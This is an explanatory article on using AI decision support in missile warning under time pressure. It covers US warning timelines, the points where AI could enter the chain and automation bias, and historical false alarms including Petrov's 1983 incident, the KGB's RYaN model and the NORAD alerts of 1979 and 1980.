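# AI decision support for assessing missile launches under time pressure

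## How a missile launch is detected and assessed, and where AI enters

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, judging whether it threatens anyone and notifying commanders. Attack assessment then means judging whether the launch is an attack, how large it is, what type of missile it involves and which targets it threatens. The United States and the Soviet Union built elaborate systems for both tasks during the Cold War, because a long-range missile takes only about half an hour to fly from one country to the other. American crews now also use the same satellites to warn soldiers and allies of conventional missiles. In either case, officers have minutes, and sometimes seconds, to decide what they are looking at.

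Computers have been part of this work from the start. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces the work to 57 Arctic radar stations that the United States and Canada completed in 1957 to spot Soviet bombers, and to an air-defence system of the same period that ran on one of the first computer networks. Radars for ballistic missiles followed in 1961 and infrared warning satellites in the 1970s. Artificial intelligence (AI) therefore enters a process that is already largely automated. Older warning software applies rules written by engineers, such as a brightness above which a heat source counts as a possible launch, while newer software learns patterns from past data.

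Most proposals would use AI for decision support, meaning software that informs or advises the person making the decision, such as a map showing a president where incoming warheads will probably land. Specialists disagree about whether such help improves an officer's judgement in a crisis, and about who is responsible for the result when it does not. Secrecy makes these disagreements harder to settle because outsiders have to rely on partly released documents, officials' statements and inference from comparable systems.

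### From the heat of the engine to the president

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts. While the engines burn, satellites can detect the hot exhaust in infrared light. The main American satellites for this purpose belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, which the United States began deploying in 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some keep pace with the Earth's rotation, while others follow long elliptical orbits.

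The satellites send their data to ground stations, where software turns it into event reports for a crew at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. In a drill there that a reporter watched for the BBC's *'Sparring in space'*, one crew member called out the country of launch and the rest repeated it back. Next, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, an alarm sounds, an operator checks the missile's trajectory and flight profile, and a second experienced operator looks at the data and agrees or disagrees. The crew then notifies an operations centre, whose staff work out which bases, ships and people are in the danger area. About half a dozen people work on each track.

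If the missile is heading for North America, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom can also track it in the middle of its flight. They bounce radio waves off the missile and do not depend on its heat, as infrared satellites do. Officials use the term "dual phenomenology" for the confirmation of an attack by two physically different kinds of sensor. The second sensor helps because different things fool each kind. Scientific American reports that reflected sunlight can trick an infrared satellite and that a flight of geese can fool a radar. But reflected sunlight returns no radar echo, and geese have no rocket plume for a satellite to detect.

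*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, describes dual phenomenology as one of three checks on a false warning. The other two are that human analysts interpret the data in light of the international situation and that senior officers confer before the president receives a final assessment. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, assesses attacks on North America. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, briefs the president on possible responses.

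### How many minutes each step takes

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the American schedule for responding to incoming Russian missiles. A satellite sees the exhaust about one minute after launch. By the fourth minute, the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. If their confidence is medium or high, staff contact the president and advisers over the next five minutes, and the head of Strategic Command gives a briefing at about the tenth minute. Ground radars pick up the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. The president can deliberate until about the seventeenth minute. Sending and authenticating the order takes about five more minutes, and the American land-based missiles take another five to leave their silos. Russian warheads begin to land between the 27th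 and 30th minutes.

On this schedule, the president first hears of the attack when the only evidence is infrared. If the radars confirm it only in the fifteenth minute, two minutes remain to weigh both kinds of evidence. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis arrives at a similar figure of two to three minutes at best. A Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority reports a looser estimate of under ten minutes, but that includes the time a president needs to absorb the information and review the options.

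Published accounts conflict on when the American system raises an alert. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that it does so only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's account, the president is on the phone before any radar has detected it. Both could be right if the early call counts as a notification and the formal attack assessment waits for the radars. In that case, the president could still face several minutes of alarm based on one kind of sensor, even though dual phenomenology protects the formal assessment.

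The minutes matter most for launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles after warning of an attack but before the attack arrives. For example, an American missile might leave its silo in the 22nd minute, while Russian warheads are still in flight. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that American planners wrote this option into the nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. It remains an option, but defenders of the present posture cited by the Council on Foreign Relations point out that nothing requires a president to use it. Chambers and colleagues add that the pressure comes mainly from missiles in silos, which cannot move out of the way. Submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so a president who waited could still retaliate.

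Shorter flights leave far less time to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that a missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in 15 minutes, or in about ten on a low trajectory. Blair's steps between the president's order and the last silo launch add up to ten minutes. If they took as long in this case, the president would have to give the order by the fifth minute of a 15-minute flight, one minute after the first confidence report. With a ten-minute flight, the last missiles could not leave their silos in time.

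Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* that a missile's flight between India and Pakistan can last as little as 300 seconds. An early-warning radar of the kind India imported from Israel could plot the missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, which leaves about three minutes. They concluded that this is enough time, at best, to confirm that the signal is genuine. Leaders would have no time to consult anyone, and any response before impact would have to be automatic.

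| Missile | Flight time | What fits into it |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental, Russia to the United States | About 30 minutes | Satellite detection at 1 minute, radar at 10 to 15, president's order by about 17 (Blair) |
| Submarine-launched, near the US coast | About 15 minutes; about 10 on a low trajectory | First confidence report at 4 minutes; order needed by about 5 for every silo to fire (worked out from Blair's intervals) |
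| Short-range, India and Pakistan | About 5 to 7 minutes | Confirmation of the signal at best, with no consultation (Mian and colleagues) |

### The trade-off in Strategic Command's instruction

The fullest public description of the rules for American warning crews is Strategic Instruction 534-16, which Strategic Command issued in September 2011. It released a redacted copy in 2018 in response to a Freedom of Information Act request from the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the instruction at length. Hayes, who directs the institute, cautions that a later instruction may have replaced it and that much of the equipment has probably changed, but considers the main design as relevant now as it was then.

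Strategic Command divides warning into three steps. Detection means identifying an event, such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, against background noise that includes the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means analysing the event's characteristics, such as location and direction, to separate launches that threaten American interests from those that do not. Notification means telling command centres who, what, when and where, in enough detail for them to act. At every step operators can adjust the trade-off between performing the task and producing anomalous reports, but Strategic Command says they can never eliminate the possibility of such reports.

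A false alarm is a report of a launch or threat that does not exist, as when a crew mistakes sunlight for a rocket plume. A miss is a failure to report a real one, as when a crew dismisses a small missile's faint plume as glare. If the software reports every heat source above a certain brightness, lowering that threshold catches fainter missiles but produces more false alarms from glare, and raising it does the reverse. With the equipment a crew already has, reducing one type of error therefore increases the other. A better sensor or better software can reduce both.

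The right balance between false alarms and missed launches depends on the consequences of each, and Strategic Command sets it differently for two kinds of warning. Strategic warning, which informs the president about attacks on the United States, must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". A false strategic warning could contribute to a nuclear war. Theatre warning goes to forces within range of shorter-range missiles. Commanders there have adopted what they call assured warning, which prioritises speed and has crews accept "the increased likelihood of false event reports". Troops lose a few minutes if they take shelter unnecessarily but may die if they get no warning.

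Theatre crews also have to handle large numbers of launches. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, it launched about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The crew on duty that night was newly formed.

The two kinds of warning have different rules but share much of their equipment. The same infrared satellites and Colorado ground station feed both, and Hayes points out that bad data or a cyberattack there could affect both at once. Engineers call this a common fault, meaning one failure that makes several apparently separate sources wrong together. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, described warning that reaches forces in the field in real time and also reaches national leaders (Combs, 2026, *No one can hear you screen*). A president can thus learn of a launch in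 a regional war through a system whose theatre branch tolerates false reports.

Some of the safeguards are weaker than their names suggest. In peacetime, a theatre operator must take two actions to send a warning message, such as pressing a release button twice, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis. Strategic Command rates a sensor system's coverage green when it reaches 75 percent of the area from which a threat might come, so up to a quarter of that area may be uncovered under a green rating. Hayes most strongly criticises the repeated demand for unambiguous information, and considers it misleading, perhaps delusional, to base procedures on the assumption that information in a real crisis will be clear.

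### Where AI could enter the chain

Saltini and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, have identified where AI might be used in the American system. They note that much of the system is secret and that they inferred several of the uses from official statements and public literature.

The most obvious use for AI is picking launches out of background noise. A U.S. Space Force general credited one warning unit with tracking thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years, so most of what the satellites detect is not a missile. Software could compare a new signal's second-by-second changes with those of known launches and sort the events faster than a crew can. Developers can also test the software on the many past cases.

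Identifying the missile type is a related task. Strategic Command lists misidentified missile types among the reporting errors it expects, and treats them as serious because the type prompts particular actions further up the chain. A program trained on the flight profiles of known missiles could suggest a type within seconds. It would be least reliable with a new missile or a familiar one on an unusual path, both cases where officers would most want help.

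The next task is matching tracks, which is part of sensor fusion, the combining of data from several sensors into one picture or estimate. For example, software might attribute a plume over the Pacific and a radar track ten minutes later to the same missile. Saltini and colleagues expect AI fusion to reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation. It could also weaken dual phenomenology if designers are careless. If the program uses the satellite report to classify a faint radar echo as a missile, the display shows two sensors in agreement, although the radar data alone would not have been convincing. Officers can guard against this only if the system lets them see each sensor's data separately.

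Later in the process, AI could summarise the evidence. Under the 2011 instruction, staff at the Missile Warning Center already do this by voice. They gather the reports, set out the worst case and point out whatever they know to be false. A language model, an AI system that produces text, could draft such a summary from many more sources. But the draft might leave out one analyst's doubt, and if it read smoothly, a reader with two minutes would find the omission hard to catch.

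Software might also suggest responses, such as moving aircraft or choosing among prepared plans. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force was leading work on a decision-support tool for the president, partly because the existing procedure relied on voice and video conferences. Such a tool need not involve AI, but Saltini and colleagues foresee AI systems that recommend courses of action within moments. Developers cannot test these recommendations as they can test launch detection, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so there are no past responses to compare them with.

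The decision to fire is separate from these tasks. In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A program that finds a plume in noisy data has no authority over any weapon, but its output can influence what the person with that authority believes.

Estimates differ on how far AI has been integrated into nuclear command and control. Saltini and colleagues judged in July 2025 that integration of advanced AI was very likely under way. Two months later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into those systems or into its formal decision procedures. He did consider indirect use, through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems, almost certain. The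 evidence for direct integration consists largely of statements by commanders and research partnerships between AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories. It shows interest and investment, but not that an AI system is advising a warning crew. Indirect use is better supported, and leaders might not know that it had influenced the information they were given.

Adding software also changes the errors people make. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an officer might confirm an attack because the screen reads "high confidence", without noticing that the radars have detected nothing. Shanahan expects this bias to be worse under time pressure, ambiguity and stress, all of which a missile warning brings. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice, as when a crew dismisses a real alert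 after a week of false ones. Correcting one can worsen the other, since an officer trained to distrust the screen will sometimes distrust it when it is correct.

The two operators in the Buckley procedure look at data from the same satellites, so the second can catch a colleague's slip but not a fault in the data itself. An AI system that feeds both screens would add another source of error that could mislead both operators.

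### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about intent

"Fog of war" is a military term for uncertainty about what is happening. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) applies it to an American president who has minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, even a small one. The term covers two kinds of uncertainty, and AI affects them very differently.

Some of the doubt is about physical facts, such as whether the object is a missile, how many there are, and where they will land. More data or faster analysis can reduce this doubt, and ordinary radar coverage reduces it as the flight goes on. The rest is about the adversary's intent. One missile might be an accident, a warning shot or the start of something larger, and its track may look the same in each case. The type of missile doesn't always show intent either. Saltini and colleagues note that some weapons and command systems serve both nuclear and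 conventional missions, which makes it hard for an opponent to tell which kind is under way.

Chambers and colleagues consider the second doubt more dangerous. They think a massive American launch against no real threat is extremely unlikely, and argue that people correctly identified every past false warning before a president had to decide how to respond. They worry more about a president who is already in a war, knows that a nuclear weapon has gone off and misreads what the adversary hoped to achieve. Their confidence about false warnings rests on a few incidents in which people had time to check. Whichever danger is greater, faster processing of sensor data helps with the first doubt, but helps with the second mainly by leaving more time for other evidence, such as intelligence reports or a call to the other side.

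Iran's recent attacks involved both kinds of doubt. In April 2024 the American crews knew that Iran had promised retaliation, but they had to learn its timing from the satellites. In June 2025 they had advance notice of the missiles Iran fired at the American base in Qatar. Colonel Ann Hughes, describing that day to the BBC, said that most launches come with no such warning.

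## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the computer model that expected an attack

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged within minutes that the alarm was false. Commentators often cite him as proof that a person is safer than a machine at assessing such alarms. In the same years the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a computer model that was supposed to show when the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt the United States into attacking. The model is relevant to Petrov's case because the meaning of an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded, and the KGB was using the model to try to measure that danger.

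### What the satellites reported and what Petrov knew

The alarm came from Oko ("eye"), a satellite system that the Soviet military had formally accepted only nine months earlier. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that its satellites could detect a burning missile against the black of space but not against the Earth's surface, so they watched the American missile fields from the side, along the edge of the planet. Of the first 13 Oko satellites, which the Soviet Union launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days, and the software was also faulty.

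Petrov was in charge of the shift at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control centre south-west of Moscow. A computer there automatically assessed the satellite data, and the operators could also look at the picture from the sensors. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) is the fullest recent reconstruction of the night. The computer first reported one launch, then several more a few minutes later, which raised the warning to "missile attack". The total eventually reached five. According to *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from Imbrie and Buchanan's book on AI and security, the screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike" and the computer gave the attack its highest confidence level. The system also passed the alarm up the chain of command without waiting for Petrov, apparently as far as the General Staff.

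The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the visual check did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported to the next command centre that he considered the alarm false. He later told David Hoffman, a Washington Post reporter, that he and his crew spent the first 15 seconds in shock. By that account, he reached his judgement less than five minutes after the alert began.

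He did not know what had caused the signal, and no other sensor could yet show whether it was false. Physics Today mentions, alongside his doubts about the satellites, that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. But American intelligence later estimated that Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of a long-range missile, against about 30 for the satellites, so a radar would have detected real missiles roughly 17 minutes after launch. The empty radar screens could therefore confirm his judgement afterwards, but they were not evidence for it in the first five minutes.

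Petrov's own explanations vary. In the account that Podvig uses, Petrov thought that an attack without warning was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more than a handful of missiles, and that the system was too new to trust. O'Reilly's *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a book on software, quotes him as arguing that attacks do not start from just one base and that a computer is "by definition, brainless". He told Hoffman that he had a funny feeling in his gut. These explanations are compatible, but he gave them years later, and they do not show how much each reason influenced him that night.

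### Sunlight, clouds and the inquiry

A likely cause of the false alarm was sunlight reflected off clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, calculated that a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a major American missile field, would have pointed almost exactly at the sun when the alarm sounded. If there were high clouds over Malmstrom, they could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Clouds usually scatter light in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the angles allowed them to act like mirrors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted one launch after another.

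The designers had chosen the sideways view partly to reduce stray sunlight, much of which the atmosphere absorbs along such a path. But high clouds sit above most of the atmosphere, so less of the sunlight they reflect is absorbed. Forden and his colleagues call their explanation a guess because they had no record of the clouds. It fits with the Soviet Union's launch of a warning satellite into a fixed position over the Atlantic in March 1984, which gave a second view of the missile fields from a very different angle.

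The military set up a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defence. According to Podvig, who cites a 1993 series in a Russian military history journal, the commission found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. Petrov believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat, because blaming human error was easier than admitting that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. The commission's finding does not disprove this, since investigators can identify a technical fault and still look for someone to punish.

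### How close it came to war

Petrov's job was to assess the satellite warning and report it. Above him were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and only the General Staff could start the procedure for a nuclear response. Many retellings wrongly give Petrov the power to decide on a counterattack. Hunt, in *The Dead Hand*, a review of Hoffman's book of the same name, writes that Petrov had ten minutes to determine whether to launch one.

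Podvig also argues that the procedure would probably have prevented a disaster. Soviet strategy was to absorb an attack and then retaliate. If leaders believed a warning, they could issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. He finds no evidence that anyone at the top considered acting on the alarm, and thinks Petrov's superiors would probably have recognised it as false without him.

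American intelligence had a more alarming picture of Soviet procedures. A presidential advisory board wrote in 1990 that Soviet leaders might have had no more than ten minutes to choose a response after confirming an attack, and it treated launch on warning as a real possibility. Podvig's account draws on people who worked inside the Soviet system and is probably the better guide to its rules. But he warns that almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available, and the rules alone don't show how frightened leaders would have behaved. It is well established that the satellites raised a serious false alarm, that Petrov reported it as false, and that the military investigated, but the claim that he saved the world depends on a guess about what other people would have done.

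### A number for the danger of attack

Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely. But in 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and by 1983 the Soviet leader, had told a KGB conference that the new American government was actively preparing for war. The KGB's programme for detecting an attack in advance was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. It consisted of a computer model of the balance of power and a worldwide effort to collect signs of war preparations.

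Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret study by the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). The National Security Archive obtained its release in 2015 after a 12-year effort. The Board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Censors blacked out parts of the text, including the sources of some of its most striking statements.

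PFIAB reports that the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of data on military, political and economic strength. About 200 KGB employees updated the data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The Board did not know the individual items but understood that the designers had chosen factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War.

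The software combined all this into one score for Soviet power, on a scale that fixed the total power of the United States at 100. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70 for a margin of safety. They considered 40 a critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The KGB had expected the score to rise as Soviet technology improved, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

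Before they entered any data, the analysts had assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. This was the most important claim behind the score, and nothing in the model as PFIAB describes it could test it. New data could only move the score up or down, and the analysts read every fall as a growing danger. If the Soviet Union spent its currency reserves on imported grain, for example, the score could drop and the apparent threat could rise, even though the US government had done nothing.

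The choice of factors had a similar effect. In a long conventional war, a country with twice the industry can wear its enemy down. Industry matters less in a nuclear war, because even a much weaker country can destroy cities in return. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A Soviet score of 45 would therefore not necessarily tempt an American president to attack. Still, the fear had some basis. American simulations for PFIAB suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required.

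RYaN is therefore a clear example of software entrenching its makers' assumptions. Experts deliberately wrote the assumption into the model, whereas language models can pick up slants from the text they learn from. Once the assumption was expressed as a number with thresholds, top officials could easily mistake it for a finding. PFIAB suspected that this numerical approach appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

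### Asking for alarming reports and receiving them

After his 1981 speech, Andropov set up a special institute in the KGB and gave it until November of that year to define what the agency's officers abroad should look for. Some officers thought the rush produced poor requirements. The KGB asked its stations for NATO war plans and the airfields for President Reagan's flying command post, but also for reports on movements of money and gold on Wall Street and of fine jewellery and rare paintings. It presumably expected rich people who knew a war was coming to move their valuables.

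In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. In London, according to PFIAB, none of the officers who worked mainly on political reporting believed that an attack was imminent. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They also felt that the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports on Western military preparations to satisfy the demand. A reader in Moscow would have seen a steady supply of worrying reports, with no way to tell that the officers behind them were unconvinced.

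American agencies may have added to the problem. The FBI told the Board that some double agents had passed the Soviets material that a suspicious reader could take as evidence of plans for a first strike. Soviet analysts also overestimated the range of the Pershing II, a missile the United States was about to deploy in West Germany. They put it at 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning, but the real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach the city.

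In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. NATO regarded the exercise as routine, but it matched what the KGB had told its officers to look for. Soviet instructions had already described NATO's nuclear consultations as a probable stage in preparing an attack. Moscow told its stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and some air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.

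PFIAB writes that the extent of the computer model's influence on the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, "is not clear". The Politburo received a monthly report from the model, but PFIAB found no link between the score and any military plan. The study also states that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of its score falling below 40, but this comes directly after a blacked-out passage, so readers cannot judge the source. The computer's location is also in doubt. The National Security Archive notes that Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who worked for Britain, said that a computer of this kind was in the Ministry of Defence.

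The evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid is stronger. A later CIA study (1997) found that those who regarded the war scare as genuine seemed closer to the truth than those who dismissed it as propaganda. But the leaders might have approved the model because they were already afraid. The evidence shows that RYaN gave their fear an official form, but not whether it made the fear worse.

### What an alarm means before and after a scare

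Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows why this background matters to an officer looking at a screen. It gives the chance of an attack once an alarm has sounded:

P(attack, given an alarm) = P(alarm, given an attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

P(attack) is the prior, the probability someone assigns to an attack before the alarm. Ideally it comes from the base rate, which is how often attacks occur. P(alarm) is the probability of any alarm, true or false.

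Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the system raises an alarm in 95 percent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of Oko's performance. Now suppose a political scare raises the prior chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, while the satellites and software stay the same. Over ten million days, the two cases work out as follows.

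| | Prior of 1 in 100,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Days with an attack | 100 | 10,000 |
| True alarms | 95 | 9,500 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 9,990 |
| Chance that an alarm means an attack | About 0.9% | About 49% |

With the lower prior, an officer who dismisses the alarm is right more than 99 times in 100, but with the higher one, the same alarm is about as likely to be real as false. People often confuse the share of attacks a system detects with the share of its alarms that are real. A system that detects 95 percent of attacks sounds 95 percent reliable, even if most of its alarms are false. A display reading "highest confidence" encourages the same mistake if the confidence refers only to how closely a signal resembles a missile.

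The rule also shows how much Petrov's argument about the number of missiles could matter. Suppose that only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while every false alarm would look that small. Of the 9,500 true alarms in the right-hand column, 95 would fit what he saw, compared with all 9,990 false alarms. The chance of an attack drops from 49 percent back to about 0.9 percent. His argument could have outweighed even a prior raised by fear, but only if its assumption was sound. Like RYaN's, it was an assumption about American strategy, and he would have mistaken a small opening strike on Soviet command posts for a false alarm.

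Nobody could have looked up the correct prior. Nearly 14,000 days passed between the end of the Second World War and September 1983 without a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. A constant rate of 1 in 1,000 per day implies about 14 attacks over that period, so that figure is far too high for an ordinary day. But the record is compatible with any rate below roughly 1 in 5,000, and it provides very little evidence about a day in the middle of a crisis, so the prior for such a day has to come from someone's judgement about the adversary.

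### Whether a machine would have done worse

Oko's computer did worse than Petrov. It mistook reflected sunlight for a launch, repeated the error four times and reported the result with its highest level of confidence. Another machine would not necessarily do worse than Petrov, because Oko's software assessed a signal from a satellite, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it considered, as Petrov did, how unlikely an attack was.

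A program with a realistic base rate could have supplied some of it. Starting from 1 in 100,000 and the illustrative error rates above, it would have calculated about a 1 percent chance of attack, close to Petrov's verdict. If its designers had taken the prior from officials who believed in RYaN, it would have calculated about 49 percent from the same satellite data. Software can learn from past sensor data how often sunlight causes false alarms, but not how often nuclear attacks occur. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) warns that the same lack of data could make an AI system fail in a real conflict.

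The machine must also be able to report that its estimate is uncertain, including when a signal is unlike anything in its records. The alarm came at the first autumn equinox after the military formally accepted Oko, so a program trained on the system's earlier data might have had few or no examples of that alignment of sun, cloud and missile field. Its usual false-alarm rate would then have been badly wrong for that night. The designers had not foreseen the problem in 1983. If they had, a program could have done better than Petrov, since the sun's position is easy to calculate. If the chance of a false alarm during such an alignment were 1 in 10, even a prior of 1 in 1,000 would give less than a 1 percent chance of attack after an alarm. Russian engineers have since added filters for such reflections and compiled a long record of natural events that look like launches.

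An officer also needs to see how the program reached its answer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, a 2023 essay, points out that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions and so cannot be certain they are correct. A partial remedy, based on Bayes' rule, would be to display the prior separately from the sensor evidence, so that an officer who thought the prior too high could replace it. A single combined score, such as RYaN's, does not allow that.

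Even a perfectly calibrated probability of attack is not enough to decide how to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that a computer does not take the enormous harm of using nuclear weapons into account unless someone programs it to. A 1 percent chance of attack would justify waking the commanders and checking other sensors, but not firing. PFIAB similarly recommended that human analysts give each interpretation of an adversary's behaviour a rough probability, then separately assess how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it.

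In two 1984 estimates, American intelligence agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) concluded that the evidence had never supported such certainty. The analysts had made this judgment without software. They were convinced that the United States would never strike first, assumed that Soviet leaders must know this, and explained away evidence to the contrary. A fair test of AI decision support should compare it with analysts like these as well as with Petrov.

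### What one good decision says about other officers

Petrov was an unusual duty officer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time improving Oko's software and worked regular shifts to stay familiar with the system. He knew its weaknesses better than most operators could, so his decision is weak evidence of how an ordinary duty officer would have reacted. Nobody knows how many other officers, if any, wrongly confirmed a false alarm, because such an incident might never have become public if a higher command centre then dismissed the alarm.

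Podvig describes several other Soviet errors. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran a training programme for a visiting official without telling his superiors, and the General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake.

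Twenty-nine of the thirty centres did not obey, which is better evidence than a single case and suggests that sound judgement was common. However, the officers were responding to a strange order, not a screen full of missiles, and some may have checked with each other before deciding. The one centre that obeyed also matters, because if a procedure relies on every officer being sceptical, eventually one will not be.

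Podvig finds that Soviet operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable and tended to read ambiguous signals as malfunctions. Their scepticism was right in each of these cases because no attack was under way. The same habit might have led them to dismiss a real attack, but no known case shows whether it would have. Because the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed, wrongly dismissing a warning would have mattered less there than in a country that intended to launch on warning.

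Better technology would justifiably weaken the habit of doubting alarms. If improved software cut false alarms from 1 day in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the probability that an alarm on an ordinary day meant an attack would rise from 0.9 percent to about 49 percent. False alarms would be far rarer, but an officer who faced one would have much less reason to doubt it than Petrov had.

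## The North American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Petrov had only one kind of sensor in his first few minutes, whereas American officers of the same period could compare infrared satellites with radars and telephone other command posts. They still received false warnings of attack. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on their live warning screens, and on 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused the screens to show false missile counts. The officers dismissed all three alarms within minutes, mainly because they could check sensor data that had bypassed the fault. Software that merges the data before anyone sees it could remove that check.

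### Three levels of conference

Four command posts shared the work of evaluating a warning. NORAD had one inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The other two were the Pentagon's command post and its backup in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the procedure the posts followed. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater wrote it after the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked them to investigate.

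In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the four posts compared their data, and NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and took the first steps to protect American forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but none had ever taken place.

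| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about seven routine conferences a day, on matters such as harmless heat sources and changes to the sensors. They considered a possible threat to North America about every four days. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But a White House memo written that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below that level, which supports the senators' count of four.

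Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and the command centre called him whenever such a conference began.

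On 3 October 1979, a radar on the west coast mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes the call that followed. Odom listened to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

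A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence. It was accurately tracking a piece of space debris. A confidence rating of this kind can correctly indicate that the equipment is working, but it is little evidence of whether an attack is under way.

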